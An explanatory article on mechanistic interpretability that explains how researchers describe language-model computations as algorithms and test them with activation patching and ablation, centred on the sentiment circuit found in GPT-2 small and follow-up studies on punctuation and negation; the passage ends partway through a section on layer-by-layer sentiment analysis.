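# Human-readable algorithms for computations inside language models, and how they are verified

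## What it means to describe a model's computation as an algorithm

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the predictions are good. No programmer writes the procedure that the trained model follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that procedure, ideally as an algorithm short enough for a person to read. In one such algorithm, for film reviews, the model finds the emotional words, stores their sentiment at a later word, and retrieves it when producing the answer.

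This research began with image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of these neurons respond to curves at a particular angle. Their incoming weights show that, at each point along the curve, the neuron takes input from simpler detectors that match the local tangent. The group then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following this explanation, and it behaved much like the original. This is a demanding check, because a vague explanation would not specify what weights to set. *Zoom In* calls a set of such detectors, together with the weights that connect them, a "circuit". In later work on language models, a circuit is any subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task.

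*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, and compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Its results covered only toy transformers of one or two layers with half of the usual components removed, while GPT-3 already had 96 layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) extended the comparison by matching the network's weights to the compiled program and its activations, the values it computes on a particular input, to the computer's memory.

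The analogy with decompiling a program is imperfect, as Olah points out in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Programmers turn a plan into source code and then compile it, whereas training goes straight from a goal to the weights. Because nobody wrote source code for the network that could be recovered, whether a short, readable version exists is an open question for each behaviour.

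### From a prompt to a prediction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) give a convenient example in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". With "incredible" and "enjoyed" in the gaps, the expected next word is something like "great", and with "horrible" and "hated" it is something like "terrible". For this task they used GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that is tiny by present standards.

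The model first splits the text into about sixteen tokens, which here are roughly the words and punctuation marks. For each token, it looks up a list of 768 numbers, called the token's embedding, and adds information about the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers has twelve attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both the heads and the MLP only add to the stream. The final vector at each position is therefore the sum of its starting value and everything the heads and MLPs added there.

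Attention heads move information between positions. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at position $i$ and earlier, and turns the matches into proportions $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. What it then writes at position $i$ is

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

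where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices of weights. The proportions settle where the head takes information from, and the two matrices settle what it takes and in what form it arrives. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable, so a researcher can study them one at a time.

An MLP processes the vector at each position separately. It passes the vector through a layer of neurons, each with a threshold-like response, and adds the result back to the stream. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final token with a stored vector for each of its roughly 50,000 possible tokens. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

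The film prompt ends with the token "is", which doesn't indicate whether the reviewer liked the film. A transformer with no layers could only predict the words that usually follow "is". MLPs alone can't add the missing information, because they process each position separately. So if GPT-2 small gives "great" a higher probability than "terrible" here, attention heads must have moved information from "incredible" or "enjoyed" to the final position, in one or more steps. An algorithmic description should identify those heads, the information they move and the path it takes.

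### Variables, steps, parts and a domain

An algorithmic description lists variables and the steps that compute one variable from another. It also assigns each variable and step to particular parts of the model, and it specifies a domain, the set of inputs over which the description should hold. For the film prompt, a variable might be "sentiment of the adjective", a step might copy that variable to the second "movie", and the assignment would name the heads that do the copying. The domain would be the set of prompts made by filling in the template. Tigges and colleagues drew on 85 adjectives and 8 verbs, which allow at most 680 prompts.

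In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) give an unusually complete example. They trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which leaves few connections to trace. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. They describe the computation in two steps. First, an early MLP computes two variables at the opening mark. One indicates that a quotation mark is present and is positive for either kind. The other indicates the kind and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Then one attention head in a later layer uses the first variable as its key and the second as its value, so that it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The whole circuit has nine connections, all of which the paper lists.

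They also state the domain, which is prompts for this task that differ only in the opening quotation mark. When they looked at the same components across the model's general training text, only some kept their meaning. That doesn't make the description any worse, but a reader who missed the domain would take it as a claim about quotation marks everywhere.

Most statements about the insides of models contain much less than an algorithm. "This neuron is about sentiment" is a label. It names one possible variable but leaves out what computes it, which components use it and on which inputs the name fits. In Olah's comparison with programming, a line such as `y = x + 5` means nothing to someone who does not know what `x` and `y` stand for, and that depends on how the rest of the program uses them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) makes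 the related argument that when nobody checks labels against what the components do, two components with the same function can get different and misleading names.

A circuit diagram shows which heads and neurons matter and how they connect, but a reader may still not know what procedure the circuit carries out. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability, and working out the steps from the diagram took them about a day of a researcher's time for each of three circuits. In another of their tasks, a model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far to estimate how deeply the list is nested, and compares the average with a threshold. An average shrinks as more tokens come in, so the model should fail on long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.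 Predicting this failure requires knowing that the circuit takes an average, which a diagram of nodes and edges may not show.

An algorithm can specify every step and still describe the wrong computation. In the film template, the adjective and the verb always agree, so an algorithm that looks only at the adjective gives the same answer on every prompt in the domain as one that looks only at the verb. Comparing outputs on those prompts therefore cannot distinguish them. Gauderis and colleagues call a match in outputs behavioural faithfulness, and a match in both outputs and intermediate values explanatory faithfulness. Only explanatory faithfulness supports a claim about mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a similar standard in *Evaluating Explanations*, where an explanation should trace a causal chain step by step and make predictions that could fail. They cite a case in which two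 research groups studying the same algorithmic task arrived at incompatible mechanisms, each apparently valid.

### Directions and superposition

Assigning a variable to a part of the model requires knowing which part represents it. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but they often don't correspond to a single variable. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which share no property that would justify a single label. The problem is more basic in the residual stream, whose 768 coordinates have no individual significance, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

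For this reason, researchers look for variables along directions. A direction is a fixed list of coefficients $d$, one for each coordinate of $x$. The variable's value is the sum of the coordinates, each multiplied by its coefficient, or $s = d \cdot x$. If $d$ is a sentiment direction, we would expect $s$ to be large and positive at the token "incredible" and large and negative at "horrible". Tigges and colleagues found that a single such direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text in the models they studied.

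A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly keeps track of far more properties than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this problem by training very small networks to compress a list of features through a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more features than it had dimensions, which is called superposition.

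When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, the features can interfere with one another. Suppose five features are represented by directions in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart, and each feature's reading is the activation's projection onto its direction. When one feature is active at strength 1, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the other two readings are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and discarding negative results leaves only the active feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each has a reading of 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.62. The same procedure then leaves only the inactive feature. Such errors are rare if features are rarely active, and a network can tolerate them.

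Because of superposition, a reading along the sentiment direction may contain traces of unrelated properties, and a change along that direction may disturb them. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues are an attempt to remove this interference through training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary dense models. However, Gao and colleagues consider weight-sparse models extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the strongest systems, so most descriptions of models that people actually use still have to deal with superposition.

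### Patching, ablation and the logit difference

A direction that tracks sentiment might still play no part in the model's answer. Researchers test whether it does by changing values inside the model, and the standard technique is activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model. The clean run uses the prompt with "incredible" and "enjoyed", and the researcher saves the internal values. The corrupted run uses "horrible" and "hated". The patched run repeats the corrupted run but replaces one component's output with the value saved from the clean run. If the answer moves back towards "great", that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

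The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the score for the right next token minus the score for a chosen wrong one, here "great" minus "terrible". Suppose it is the sum of three contributions: one from heads that read the emotional words directly, one that passes through a head writing at the second "movie", and one from everything else. The figures below are invented.

| Run | Direct reading | Head at "movie" | Everything else | Logit difference |
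|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| Corrupted | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Corrupted, head's output from clean run | −1.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Clean, head's output at zero | +1.5 | 0 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| Clean, head's output at its average | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +3.0 |

The patching effect is the share of the lost ground that the patch wins back:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1.0 - (-1.0)}{4.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.4$$

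The last two rows show ablation, which removes a component's contribution instead of exchanging it. Setting the head to zero lowers the score by 1.5. Setting it to its average over the two prompts lowers the score by only 1.0, because the average keeps the part of the output that is the same for both. The "everything else" column, which might be a general leaning towards praise, has a patching effect of zero, although ablating it would lower the score by 1.0. This is because patching measures only what differs between the two prompts. That makes it precise, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that a result holds for the chosen prompts and supports no claim about others.

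Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting a corrupted value into the clean run to see how it affects the output. In the invented example this gives 0.4 again because the contributions add, but components in real models interact. If a later component needs two inputs together, restoring one in the corrupted run has no effect, but corrupting one in the clean run impairs the output. If either input is enough, the pattern reverses. A component that appears to have no effect in one kind of experiment may therefore be essential in the other. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing build on patching to test whole descriptions.

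Researchers favour the logit difference over probability because contributions to the residual stream add up in the logits, apart from a rescaling step before the output, whereas their effect on probability depends on the starting point. With only two candidate words, a component that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of the right word by 46 percentage points if the difference was −1, but by under 2 points if it was −6. The logit difference can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe. In the example, a patch that only damaged the model, leaving "great" and "terrible" with equal logits, would move the difference from −1.0 to 0 and score 0.2 without restoring anything. Looking at the two logits separately helps to detect this.

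The choice of corrupted prompt also matters. Zhang and Nanda repeated an experiment on how GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, recalls facts. Adding random noise to the key words produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as swapping in similar words did. They prefer swapping because noise may push the model into states that no real text would produce.

### Length and error

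A list of GPT-2 small's more than a hundred million weights describes exactly what the model does, but nobody can learn how the model works by reading it. The rule "the answer follows the adjective" is easy to read and may well fit every prompt in the film template, although it fails on phrases like "not incredible". A table of every prompt in the template with the model's answers would be exact for those prompts, but it would grow with every new adjective and would contain no mechanism. An algorithm is useful because it need not get longer as it covers more inputs. Olah gives this as the reason programmers can understand software whose possible inputs nobody could list.

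Gauderis and colleagues put the trade-off in terms of description length, the number of bits it takes to write something down:

$$L(\text{behaviour}) = L(\text{description}) + L(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{description})$$

The first term on the right is the length of the description, and the second is the length of the corrections needed to get from the description to what the model does. The list of weights has an enormous first term and a second term of zero, while the slogan about adjectives has a tiny first term and, over ordinary English, a large second one. One proposal is to fix a tolerable error and look for the shortest description that stays within it, rather than minimise the sum. Either term is easy to reduce by increasing the other, so a claim that reports only one of them is hard to judge.

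Some experimental work already weighs the length of an explanation against its error. For each task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of error. At equal error, the circuits in their sparse models were about sixteen times smaller than those in comparable dense models. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a circuit that recovers 80% of a model's performance with 1% of its components to one that recovers 90% with 10%. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) builds the trade-off into its definition of a mechanism and looks for simple components that are faithful to the network, with only a few needed for any one input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses the length of a mathematical proof about the model, and its error is the gap between the performance the proof guarantees and the model's actual performance.

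Length is the harder of the two to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures, which can rank explanations differently: the number of entities in an explanation, the number of bits, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it. They also define length relative to background knowledge. "Find the emotional words" takes only four words because the reader already knows which words are emotional. The model has to store that knowledge in its weights, so a description that leaves it out relies on the reader to supply it. A fair count would either include the word list or state that the description excludes it.

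A short description of a model's computation may not exist. Olah warns against expecting one, and thinks understanding a network should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program. For some behaviours, the error may fall only as the description grows towards the size of the model.

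## A three-step algorithm for sentiment in GPT-2

For the film template, Tigges and colleagues did propose a short description. They concluded that GPT-2 small completes "This movie is" in three steps:

1. It identifies the sentiment of the adjective and of the verb.
2. Some attention heads write that sentiment to the second "movie", just before the final "is".
3. Later heads read the adjective, the verb and the second "movie", and write what they find at "is", where the model predicts the next word.

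Nine of the model's 144 attention heads carry out the second and third steps. The preprint dates from October 2023, and a revised version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), appeared at the BlackboxNLP workshop. The revision moves the circuit analysis to an appendix, adds a test on long reviews and repeats some experiments on other models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The main figures for the circuit and for short reviews are the same in both versions.

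### The sentiment neuron

Six years earlier, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) had found sentiment inside a language model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next character. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary, here made up of 4,096 numbers. They then trained a simple classifier to sort reviews into positive and negative using those numbers, and noticed that it relied heavily on one of them. A threshold on this "sentiment neuron" sorted 92.30% of film reviews from the IMDB website correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 numbers. The network tended to write favourable reviews when they held the neuron at 1 and unfavourable ones when they held it at −1.

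OpenAI's blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) points out that the neuron's value often changes sharply at the end of a phrase or sentence. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value drops after "lost" and drops further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no sentiment. Tigges and colleagues later found something similar in transformers at punctuation marks.

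Radford and colleagues inferred that the neuron held almost all the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by removing the neuron. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews labelled by people. A classifier trained without the neuron scored 91.87%, and one trained with it scored 91.76%. Classifiers given 100 randomly chosen neurons usually did better than one given only the sentiment neuron. The network also kept information about sentiment elsewhere, so the neuron, though sufficient for good classification, was not necessary.

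In both studies, a separately trained classifier did the sorting, so the accuracy figures show what information the network contained, but not what it used to predict text. Only the experiment with the fixed neuron addressed that. Tigges and colleagues focused their study on interventions of this kind.

### Five ways to find a direction

They looked for sentiment along a direction in the residual stream. They ran film prompts through the model and recorded the residual stream at the adjective, using 55 of their 85 adjectives to find the direction and keeping the other 30 for testing, along with the verbs. The simplest of their five methods is the mean difference:

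$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} a_p \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} a_n$$

Here $P$ and $N$ are the sets of positive and negative prompts, and $a_x$ is the residual stream at the adjective in prompt $x$. The subtraction largely cancels out whatever the two sets have in common, such as all these words being adjectives.

Two of the other methods, K-means and principal component analysis (PCA), ignore the labels. K-means divides the vectors into two clusters and takes the line between their centres, while PCA takes the direction along which the vectors vary most. Logistic regression uses the labels to train a classifier that separates positive from negative vectors, and takes the classifier's weights as the direction. The fifth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), swaps the value along a candidate direction between a positive and a negative prompt, measures how much the model's logit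 difference changes, and adjusts the direction to maximise that change.

Tigges and colleagues compared the results using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In GPT-2 small, the five directions had similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.02 with a random direction. They took the five to be noisy estimates of a single direction. That is reasonable, although a similarity of 0.73 still means an angle of about 43 degrees. Agreement was weaker in some of the models added for the published version. The lowest similarity was 0.46 in Gemma-2B and 0.30 in StableLM-3B. Unrelated directions in such large spaces would almost never be even that similar, but the methods are clearly not interchangeable.

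The direction also picked out emotional words in ordinary web text. Tigges and colleagues took the tokens with the top and bottom 0.1% of values along it in GPT-2 small and asked GPT-4 to label them. They report that the direction's classifications matched GPT-4's labels for 81% to 91% of these tokens, depending on the method. The preprint gave 78% to 89% and ranked the methods differently. The published paper gives the same five accuracies for Pythia-2.8b, a larger model, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error. The circuit experiments don't depend on these numbers.

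It is also unclear whether the model has one sentiment direction with positive and negative ends or two separate directions. Tigges and colleagues argue that the distinction is not well defined, because they also found a direction for emotionally charged words in general. If $x$ is that direction and $y$ is the sentiment direction, then $x + y$ represents positive sentiment and $x - y$ represents negative sentiment, so either pair of directions can be computed from the other.

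### Nine attention heads

To find the heads, the team used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's output for only one chosen receiver. This lets researchers work backwards from the answer, one connection at a time.

They began with the final output as the receiver and looked for heads that changed the logit difference by at least 5%. They found four: 8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4, where the first number is the layer, counted from zero, and the second is the head. They then examined where each head attended, weighting the attention by the size of the value vector at each position, since a head may attend strongly to a token and copy almost nothing from it. Heads 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4 attended mainly to the adjective and the verb. Head 8.5 attended mainly to the second "movie", which 9.2 also attended to.

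Since "movie" expresses no sentiment, any sentiment information at its position must have come from other positions. Path patching with heads 8.5 and 9.2 as receivers identified heads 7.1 and 7.5, which attend from "movie" to the adjective and the verb. Patching these heads' outputs through the two receivers changed the logit difference by 7% and 4%, but patching at other positions did not have this effect. A lower threshold added three weaker heads, 6.4, 9.10 and 11.9.

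| Role | Heads | Reads from | Writes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store sentiment | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | adjective and verb | second "movie" |
| Read stored sentiment | 8.5, 9.10 | second "movie" | "is" |
| Read both | 9.2 | adjective and second "movie" | "is" |
| Read the words directly | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | adjective and verb | "is" |

The order of the layers would allow this, because the heads that store sentiment are in layers 6 and 7, before any of the heads that read it.

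The table lists no heads for the first step. The patching experiments gave no sign that the answer depends on what other components write at the adjective or the verb, which suggests that the sentiment is already in the words' embeddings. Two clusters fitted to the training adjectives before the first layer also support this, since they correctly sorted all of the held-out adjectives and 83% of the verbs. So in this template, the model probably identifies the sentiment by looking it up in the word's embedding.

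The description also doesn't specify how the heads combine the adjective with the verb. They might add the two values or use only the stronger one. The template can't distinguish these rules because its adjective and verb always have the same sentiment. A prompt such as "this movie was horrible, I enjoyed it" would help distinguish them, but it falls outside the domain.

### Patching along the direction

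The next experiment asked how much of the circuit's information lies along the sentiment direction. Directional patching changes a vector $x$ along one direction only:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d + (x_{\text{other}} \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

Here $\hat d$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $x_{\text{other}}$ is the corresponding vector from the prompt with the opposite sentiment. The formula replaces the old sentiment value with the new one and leaves everything at right angles to $\hat d$ unchanged.

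Tigges and colleagues patched the whole circuit at the adjective and the verb. Changing only the sentiment direction moved the logit difference by 54.8% and switched the prediction between positive and negative on 58.3% of prompts. Changing all directions moved the logit difference by 75% and switched the prediction on 97% of prompts. On their patching scale, 50% brings the logit difference to zero and 100% reverses it completely, so an average of 75% is consistent with a switch on nearly every prompt.

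One direction out of 768 thus accounts for about three fifths of the circuit's effect measured by switches, and nearly three quarters measured by logit difference. This is good evidence that the circuit takes largely a single number from the two words. It is much weaker evidence for the detour through "movie", because the direct and stored routes start from the same two words, so the patch changes both routes at once. In GPT-2 small, the specific evidence for the second step comes from path patching, which produced shifts of 7% and 4%. These shifts are small, but the detour appears to be real.

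The team then tested the direction on real reviews from the Treebank, using Pythia-1.4b, from a family of open research models. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each phrase and compared the model's scores for "Positive" and "Negative". They discarded the 17% of phrases that the model got wrong and formed 460 pairs of phrases with the same number of tokens. They found the directions using only the film template and patched a single layer. The results below use each method's best layer, and the mean difference and PCA figures come from the preprint.

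| Method | Template, predictions switched | Reviews, predictions switched | Reviews, mean change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

A direction learned from a few dozen adjectives in an artificial sentence was enough to switch the model's classification of more than half of the real phrases. This is the strongest evidence that the sentiment variable exists outside the template. It doesn't support the claim about the nine heads, which belong to a different model.

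The 53.5% also applies only to DAS. The other methods switched between 12% and 17% of reviews, still far more than the random direction did. DAS may do better because it finds the direction the model uses, but it also searches directly for whatever changes the answer, and directions learned this way can give misleading results. The team acknowledges the risk of overfitting. When they let DAS use two or three dimensions instead of one, the share of reviews switched fell to 49.0% and 39.4%. The extra dimensions seem to have captured peculiarities of the template, which suggests that what the template and the reviews share is close to one-dimensional.

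### Sentiment stored at punctuation

Tigges and colleagues call the storage of information at a neutral token the "summarization motif". To study it, they wrote short stories with two characters. One "hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", while the other "loves parties, and joins them whenever possible". Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the prompt ends with a phrase such as "Jack feels very". They measured the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous". To answer correctly, a model must track which character has which attitude. The smallest model that could do this was Pythia-2.8b.

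Path patching again traced the sentiment information back through neutral tokens. The most important heads at the end of the prompt read from the repeated name and from "feels". The heads writing at those two tokens attended most to the comma after the relevant character's attitude, as in "Jack loves parties,". So the information seems to move from the phrase to the comma, then to the name or "feels", and finally to the last word. The team did not fully work out how it gets from the phrase to the comma.

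Attention to a comma doesn't prove that the comma holds sentiment, so they patched its contents. They exchanged "loves" and "hates" and replaced the value vectors, the information that heads copy, at selected positions. They froze the attention proportions $A_{ij}$ so that each head kept reading from the same positions, since the altered commas could otherwise have shifted its attention elsewhere.

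In Pythia-2.8b, patching the phrases before the commas while holding the punctuation at its old values lowered the logit difference by 38%. Patching only the punctuation lowered it by 37%, so the phrases and the punctuation contributed about equally. Patching all the value vectors lowered it by 75%. According to the preprint, the punctuation patch covered only the two commas, but according to the published version, it covered two commas and two full stops. Both report 37%.

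The published version repeats the experiment on six other models. The last column below divides the punctuation effect by the effect of patching everything.

| Model | All values | Phrases before commas | Commas and full stops | Punctuation as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −75% | −38% | −37% | 49% |
| Pythia-6.9b | −152% | −46% | −68% | 45% |
| Mistral-7b | −155% | −16% | −100% | 65% |
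| Gemma-2b | −152% | −68% | −42% | 28% |
| Gemma-7b | −120% | −42% | −52% | 43% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −181% | −71% | −72% | 40% |
| Qwen-7b | −145% | −32% | −36% | 25% |

Punctuation matters in all seven models, but the even split in Pythia-2.8b is not typical. Pythia-2.8b is the only model where the two partial effects add up to the total. In Qwen-7b, they account for less than half of the total. Some of the missing effect may come from the words after each comma, such as "and joins them", or from interactions between positions.

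The team also tested whether stored sentiment matters more over longer distances. They inserted irrelevant sentences after each character's attitude, such as one about a hat or a bicycle ride, and compared the effect of patching the full stop with that of patching the phrase before it. The full stop had 0.29 times the effect of the phrase with no inserted text, and this ratio rose to 0.63, 0.92 and 1.15 with 10, 18 and 22 inserted tokens. This fits the idea that a model relies on summaries when the original words are far away. However, the ratio could also rise because the phrase loses influence, and the longest insertion was only about one sentence. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the effect may grow in models that handle long texts, but they call these results a first step.

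Later studies suggest that the role of punctuation depends on the model and the task. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models on small logic puzzles and set the activations of selected tokens to zero. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, full stops and question marks were necessary and sufficient: accuracy collapsed when they were zeroed and held up when almost everything else was. The same was true of only one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of none in Gemma. Gemma did rely on punctuation in the party stories, so finding no effect in one task is weak evidence about another. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, found that deleting minor words and commas from the input text lowers scores on general benchmarks. This is consistent with such tokens having a broader role, but it doesn't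 show what they store.

### Ablation on real reviews

The party stories are artificial, so the team returned to the Treebank with Pythia-2.8b. They kept only reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then replaced the value along the DAS direction with its average, at every token and in every layer. Accuracy fell to 62%. The same replacement along random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

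A model that had no information about sentiment would still be right about half the time, so only 50 of the original 100 points were above chance. The ablation removed 38 of them:

$$\frac{100 - 62}{100 - 50} = \frac{38}{50} = 76\%$$

Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, to 82%:

$$\frac{100 - 82}{100 - 50} = \frac{18}{50} = 36\%$$

These are the 76% and 36% in the preprint's abstract. The published abstract gives the plain accuracies instead. The commas account for 18 of the 38 lost points, or 47%, so both versions report that nearly half of the effect passes through them. The share is smaller when measured by logit difference, which fell by 71% when the team ablated the direction everywhere and by 18% when they ablated it only at commas. By this measure, the commas account for about a quarter of the effect. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips between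 positive and negative, and a modest change can flip a close case.

The team also replaced the entire residual stream at the commas with its average over all commas. Accuracy fell by 19 points, compared with 18 when only the sentiment direction was changed, so almost all the information at the commas that is useful for this task seems to lie along that direction. The result supports the idea behind the second step, that a model stores sentiment at a neutral token, using text that wasn't written for the experiment. However, this evidence comes from commas in Pythia-2.8b, not from the word "movie" in GPT-2 small.

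The published version adds longer IMDB reviews, most of them several sentences long. On 2,000 reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, ablating the direction everywhere reduced accuracy from 100% to 57%, a loss of 86% of the above-chance accuracy.

More recent work has found similar directions in newer models, but the effects of removing them vary widely. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, derived a direction from short passages about nine emotional categories and removed it throughout the network. Accuracy on Treebank sentences fell by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, while removing random directions lowered it by less than one point on average. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used a stricter control. They removed the space spanned by eight emotion directions from one layer of two Qwen2.5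 models, and compared this with removing random spaces, adjusted so that the activations changed by the same amount. On tweets, removing the emotion space lowered scores by only 2.39 and 1.10 points more than removing the random spaces. This result does not contradict the earlier one, because the directions came from emotions rather than from sentiment itself and the study altered only one layer. But it shows that a large drop after ablation is hard to interpret without a control that changes the activations by the same amount.

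A direction can also strongly affect the answer while accounting for only a small part of the difference between positive and negative text. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative versions of the same events in several tones and for several audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average difference between the representations of the two versions pointed in almost the same direction whatever the tone or audience, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98. For an individual pair, though, this shared direction captured only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Some of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience, and a description with one sentiment number per word would leave that variation out.

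### The MLPs and the unexplained remainder

Tigges and colleagues looked almost exclusively at attention heads, and the three-step description gives the MLPs no role. The MLPs may do little in a template where each word's sentiment is fixed in advance, but the study did not establish this. They also found individual MLP neurons that write strongly along the sentiment direction, some of which respond to negated phrases such as "not hesitate". The film template contains no negation, so the three steps could describe it well without including the components that handle negation elsewhere.

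The circuit also leaves part of the behaviour within the template unexplained. Patching it at the adjective and verb along all directions moved the logit difference 75% of the way to a complete reversal. Tigges and colleagues suggest that they missed some components, perhaps because the information is spread thinly over many of them. They also mention self-repair, in which later components compensate for a disturbed one and make it look less important than it is. If the missing components do the same work as the nine heads, the three steps are still correct and only the list of heads is incomplete. The algorithm lacks a step if they do something else, and further interventions on the separate steps would be needed to find out which is true.

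## Negation and context in sentiment

In the three-step account, the model first looks up the sentiment of each emotional word. That lookup gives the wrong value for "good" in "not good", for "great" in "Great, another meeting" and for "terrifying" in praise of a horror film. A description that covers these phrases needs at least one more step, in which context changes a word's sentiment, and must include where in the model this happens.

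Attention heads can't use information from later tokens, so where a model can correct a word's sentiment depends on where the clue appears. In "not good" and "the horror movie was terrifying", the clue comes before the emotional word, so heads can bring it to that word's position and the model can correct the sentiment there. In "Great, another meeting", the clue comes after "Great", so any correction has to happen at a later token.

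Tigges and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 small corrects the sentiment of a negated word at the word itself. They measured the value along the sentiment direction at the negated word in 27 examples, such as "don't doubt it". Between layer 1 and layer 10, the value flipped in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on the method used to find the direction. They did not intervene on the flipped value, so it is unclear whether the model's predictions depend on it. They suspected that MLPs cause much of the flip, but left identifying the circuit to future research.

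### Sentiment layer by layer

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched each of GPT-2's twelve layers in turn to find where the model corrects sentiment for context. The hypothesis was that early layers detect emotional words and middle layers, from 4 to 8, adjust the sentiment of those words to fit the context.

The results supported the first stage. The effect of patching at emotional words was largest in layers 0 to 3 and peaked in layer 0. It also varied less between sentences in these layers, with an average variability of 0.038, compared with 0.356 in the later layers. This fits the idea that the model looks up a word's sentiment almost immediately, before context changes it.

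Hatua's test used 8,000 pairs of sentences that differed in negation, sarcasm, film genre, intensifiers and other features. Eight features, including simple negation and sarcasm, had their strongest effect in layer 11, the last one, and the others peaked in layers 0 to 2. None peaked in layers 4 to 7, where Hatua expected the second stage. The paper lists 14 features when it describes the data but counts 15 in the results, probably because it counts the contrast between "would have been outstanding" and "was outstanding" in both the early and the late group. The share that peaks in layer 11 is therefore 57% in one passage and 53% in another.

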